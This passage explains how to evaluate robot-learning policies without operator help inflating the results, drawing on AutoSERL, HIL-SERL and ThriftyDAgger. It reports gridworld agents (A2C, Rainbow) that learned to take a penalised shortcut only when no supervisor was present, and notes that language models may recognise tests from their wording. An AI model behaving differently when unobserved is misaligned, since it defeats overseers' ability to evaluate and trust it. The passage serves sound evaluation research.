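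One tested safeguard is to withdraw the help before training ends, as AutoSERL does. When AutoSERL's takeovers were left on, the drawer-opening policy eventually got worse. The other safeguard is to test the policy without help, as the HIL-SERL and ThriftyDAgger papers did. If an unaided failure could break something, the operator can stay ready to stop the arm and count every stop as a failure. This may slightly underestimate the policy, but it keeps the operator's help from inflating the result.

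The test also has to resemble normal use in every way the learner can detect. In another of Leike and colleagues' grids, a supervisor was present in half the attempts, and the agent could see when. A shortcut carried a penalty only in those attempts. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent, so a test with the supervisor present would have missed it. For a robot arm, it may be enough to keep the operator out of the camera's view. Disguising a test from a language model is harder, because the model may recognise it from the wording of the task.
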